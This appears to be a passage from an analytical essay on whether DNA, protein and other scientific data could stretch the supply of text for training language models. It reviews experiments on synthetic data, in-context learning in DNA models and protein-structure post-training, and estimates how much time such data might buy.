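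In a further test, the benefit disappeared as the amount of text grew. A 336-million-parameter model still gained from patterns or brackets when it had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the best starting values, but it no longer gained with 1 billion tokens.

When compute was fixed, the artificial data never beat text. Even models with only 100 million distinct tokens of text learned more from repeating that text than from using 1, 5 or 10% of their compute on artificial data. Artificial data also failed to beat text for a model with 881 million parameters and a budget of 50 billion tokens.

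Stern and colleagues also found that models began to forget the artificial data as soon as training on text started. Mixing it in throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve the models' text. They didn't test models as large as the 3-billion-parameter one in the earlier study, and they couldn't fully tune their largest runs, so there may still be some benefit at larger scales. But much of the reported gain seems to have come from comparing models trained on the artificial data with a badly initialized model, and choosing better initial values requires no extra training.

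Even a lasting gain would be a weak argument for training on scientific archives. If the gain comes from the data's structure, a program can generate unlimited structured sequences at whatever difficulty works best, without the noise and repetition in DNA.

### What a DNA model can learn from examples

There is direct evidence that training on DNA can give a model at least one general skill, in-context learning, which is the ability to work out a rule from examples in the input without any change to the model's parameters. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found this ability in Evo 2, a DNA model that was not trained on human language. Some researchers have attributed in-context learning to special properties of human language.

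The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every digit. Each prompt gave a model between 1 and 128 examples of a rule and a new string to transform. The prompts represented 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo 2, and with two randomly chosen digits for Qwen3, a family of text models from Alibaba. The largest Qwen3 model tested had 14 billion parameters and had used about 40% more training compute than the largest Evo 2 model.

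Accuracy rose steadily for both Evo 2 and Qwen3 each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo 2 models got over 40% of the answers right and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35%. Guessing the most common answer in the examples did much worse and didn't improve with more examples. Evo 2 improved a lot between 1 and 7 billion parameters but hardly at all between 7 and 40 billion.

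The experiment doesn't show that Evo 2 is better at in-context learning than a text model. The prompts were long strings of a few repeated symbols, which look like Evo 2's training data and unlike Qwen3's. Qwen3 copied strings correctly only 12.5% of the time in this format, although it does so easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Breslow and colleagues present their result only as proof that in-context learning exists in a DNA model.

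Language models already learn this skill from text, so adding DNA could improve them only if they learned the skill better from DNA or learned something from it that text doesn't teach. The experiment doesn't test this, because neither family of models trained on both text and DNA.

### Language models trained on scientific data

Several groups have trained models on both text and scientific data. Meta trained Galactica (2022) mostly on scientific papers, along with some protein sequences and chemical formulas. Microsoft's NatureLM (2025) combined text with molecules, materials, proteins, DNA and RNA. The Shanghai AI Laboratory continued training Intern-S1 (2025) on 5 trillion tokens. About half of them came from scientific fields, but much of that half was text.

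Measurements make up a larger share of the training data in newer and smaller projects. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) describes DNAHLM, a model trained on equal amounts of human DNA and Wikipedia. *BioMatrix* (2026) continued training a language model on 304.4 billion tokens of text, molecules and proteins, including protein structures.

These projects aimed to build models useful for science, and their data mixtures change several things at once. If a model trained on papers and proteins does better on a general test, the papers alone may explain the improvement. A proper test would be to train two models on the same text with the same compute, adding DNA for one and more passes over the text for the other. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether the exchange rate rises with scale, as it seems to for speech.

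The best evidence that scientific measurements can improve general reasoning comes from a much smaller experiment. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 proteins with known three-dimensional structures and used a program to write 12 questions about each, such as whether two of its amino acids touch. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an existing model with 9 billion parameters, to answer the questions. The training also rewarded internal representations from which a separate program could reconstruct the protein's shape.

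Afterwards, the researchers tested the model on ten sets of questions about space, graphs, science and general reasoning, none of which required a protein structure as input. The model improved on all ten, and its average score rose from 45.09% to 48.33%. Three control experiments used the same question format but replaced the true answers.

| Training | Change in average score (percentage points) |
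|---|---|
| Real protein structures | +3.23 |
| Answers calculated from random points in space | +0.92 |
| Answers the model only had to copy | −0.09 |
| Answers taken from other proteins | −0.27 |

The controls make it unlikely that the whole gain came from the model getting used to the question format, although Liu and colleagues can't rule out that this explains part of it. Individual scores are noisier than the averages. For example, on SciBench, a test of scientific problem solving, training on answers taken from other proteins raised the score by 2.5 points, compared with only 1.0 for the correct answers.

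The gain also depended on the model. Training on the questions alone produced a larger gain, about 5 points, in smaller versions of Qwen3.5. The same training produced a gain of 1.5 points in InternVL3.5-8B and none in Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

This result supports the case for scientific data, but it comes from post-training on very little data. The 1,000 proteins contain fewer than 200,000 amino acids in total. The gain peaked at 3.7 points with 2,000 proteins and fell to 3.0 with 4,000, though the larger sets also involved more training steps. Data that stops helping after a few thousand examples can be very valuable and still replace almost no pretraining text. The questions also stated relationships explicitly, in a structure that a program could check, which is very different from predicting raw DNA one letter at a time.

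### How much time could scientific data buy?

Suppose that developers have 400 trillion tokens of text, counting the benefit of repetition, and somehow add 10,000 trillion tokens of scientific data. That is 250 times the high estimate for distinct DNA in public archives, so it is a deliberately generous figure. The data grows by a factor of 1 + wS/T, or 1 + 25w, and by the earlier formula for added supply, the time it buys is

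ln(1 + 25w) / ln 2.4

years. The table also gives a more realistic case, in which developers use the 40 trillion distinct bases in the archives and get the same fourfold benefit from repeating them as from repeating text. That makes 160 trillion tokens.

| Exchange rate | Time bought by 10,000 trillion tokens | Time bought by 160 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 days | 4 hours |
| 0.01 | 3 months | 2 days |
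| 0.1 | 1.4 years | 16 days |
| 1 | 3.7 years | 5 months |

Nobody has measured how much English text one unit of DNA data or telescope images can replace in training. Results for other data suggest that 0.1 units would be surprisingly high. One unit of text replaced about 0.01 units of Python, which resembles text far more than DNA resembles English, although that figure comes from small models. Estimates for images range from about zero to −0.5.

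A negative rate would bring the shortage closer. If scientific data interfered with text as strongly as images did in Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, adding 10,000 trillion tokens of it would make the 400 trillion tokens of text worth only about 230 trillion, and the shortage would arrive about seven months sooner. That mixture is 96% scientific data, far outside the range they tested, so this estimate illustrates only the direction of the risk.

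Even the positive figures are optimistic, because they ignore the compute used in training, which is the same for every token regardless of how much it improves the model. Adding 10,000 trillion scientific tokens to 400 trillion tokens of text means that training a model of a given size takes 26 times as much compute. At an exchange rate of 0.1, the combined data is equivalent to 3.5 times as much text, which would take only 3.5 times as much compute to train on. The developer therefore needs about seven times as much compute as it would with text alone to get the same improvement.

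If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer would have to wait about 1.2 years for the extra compute, which would cancel most of the 1.4 years that the data was supposed to add. At an exchange rate of 0.001, the developer would use 26 times as much compute for the same benefit as 2.5% more text.

A developer would compare scientific data with other uses of the same compute, such as repeating good text. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeated text is worth more than a tenth as much as fresh text until about the 37th pass. Scientific data with an exchange rate of 0.1 would become the better choice only after that, or earlier if overfitting made the repetition harmful. For a developer making four or five passes, scientific data would need an exchange rate of about 0.8 to match another pass over the text.

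### Gains that text loss can't show

Defenders of scientific data can object that a model's English is the wrong test, because loss on web pages doesn't measure whether the model understands DNA. On this view, training on a source could still be well worth the compute even if its exchange rate is zero.

The best mix of training data depends on what the developer wants the model to do well. Khandelwal and colleagues used their law to plan a run of 15 trillion tokens for a developer who cares equally about text, images and audio. The best plan used only 9.7 trillion of the 15 trillion text tokens available and filled the rest of the run with images and audio, although their law predicts that images make the model worse at text. A developer who cared as much about predicting DNA as about predicting English would also train on a lot of DNA, whether or not text was running out.

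This is a good reason to build scientific models, but it changes what scaling means, because adding DNA would make the model able to do more things without making it better at writing, programming or law, where developers now feel the shortage of text. Developers can also keep the language model's capacity free for language and let it call a specialized program, such as AlphaFold or GPN-Star, for scientific tasks.

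Training one model to have both abilities has a clearer advantage when a task needs them together, such as explaining in words why a newly discovered mutation might cause a disease. Raw sequence doesn't link mutations to diseases, so the data most likely to help describes measurements in language, as medical records do for patients' genomes and the protein questions did for molecular structures. Such data is much scarcer than raw DNA, and much of it is private.
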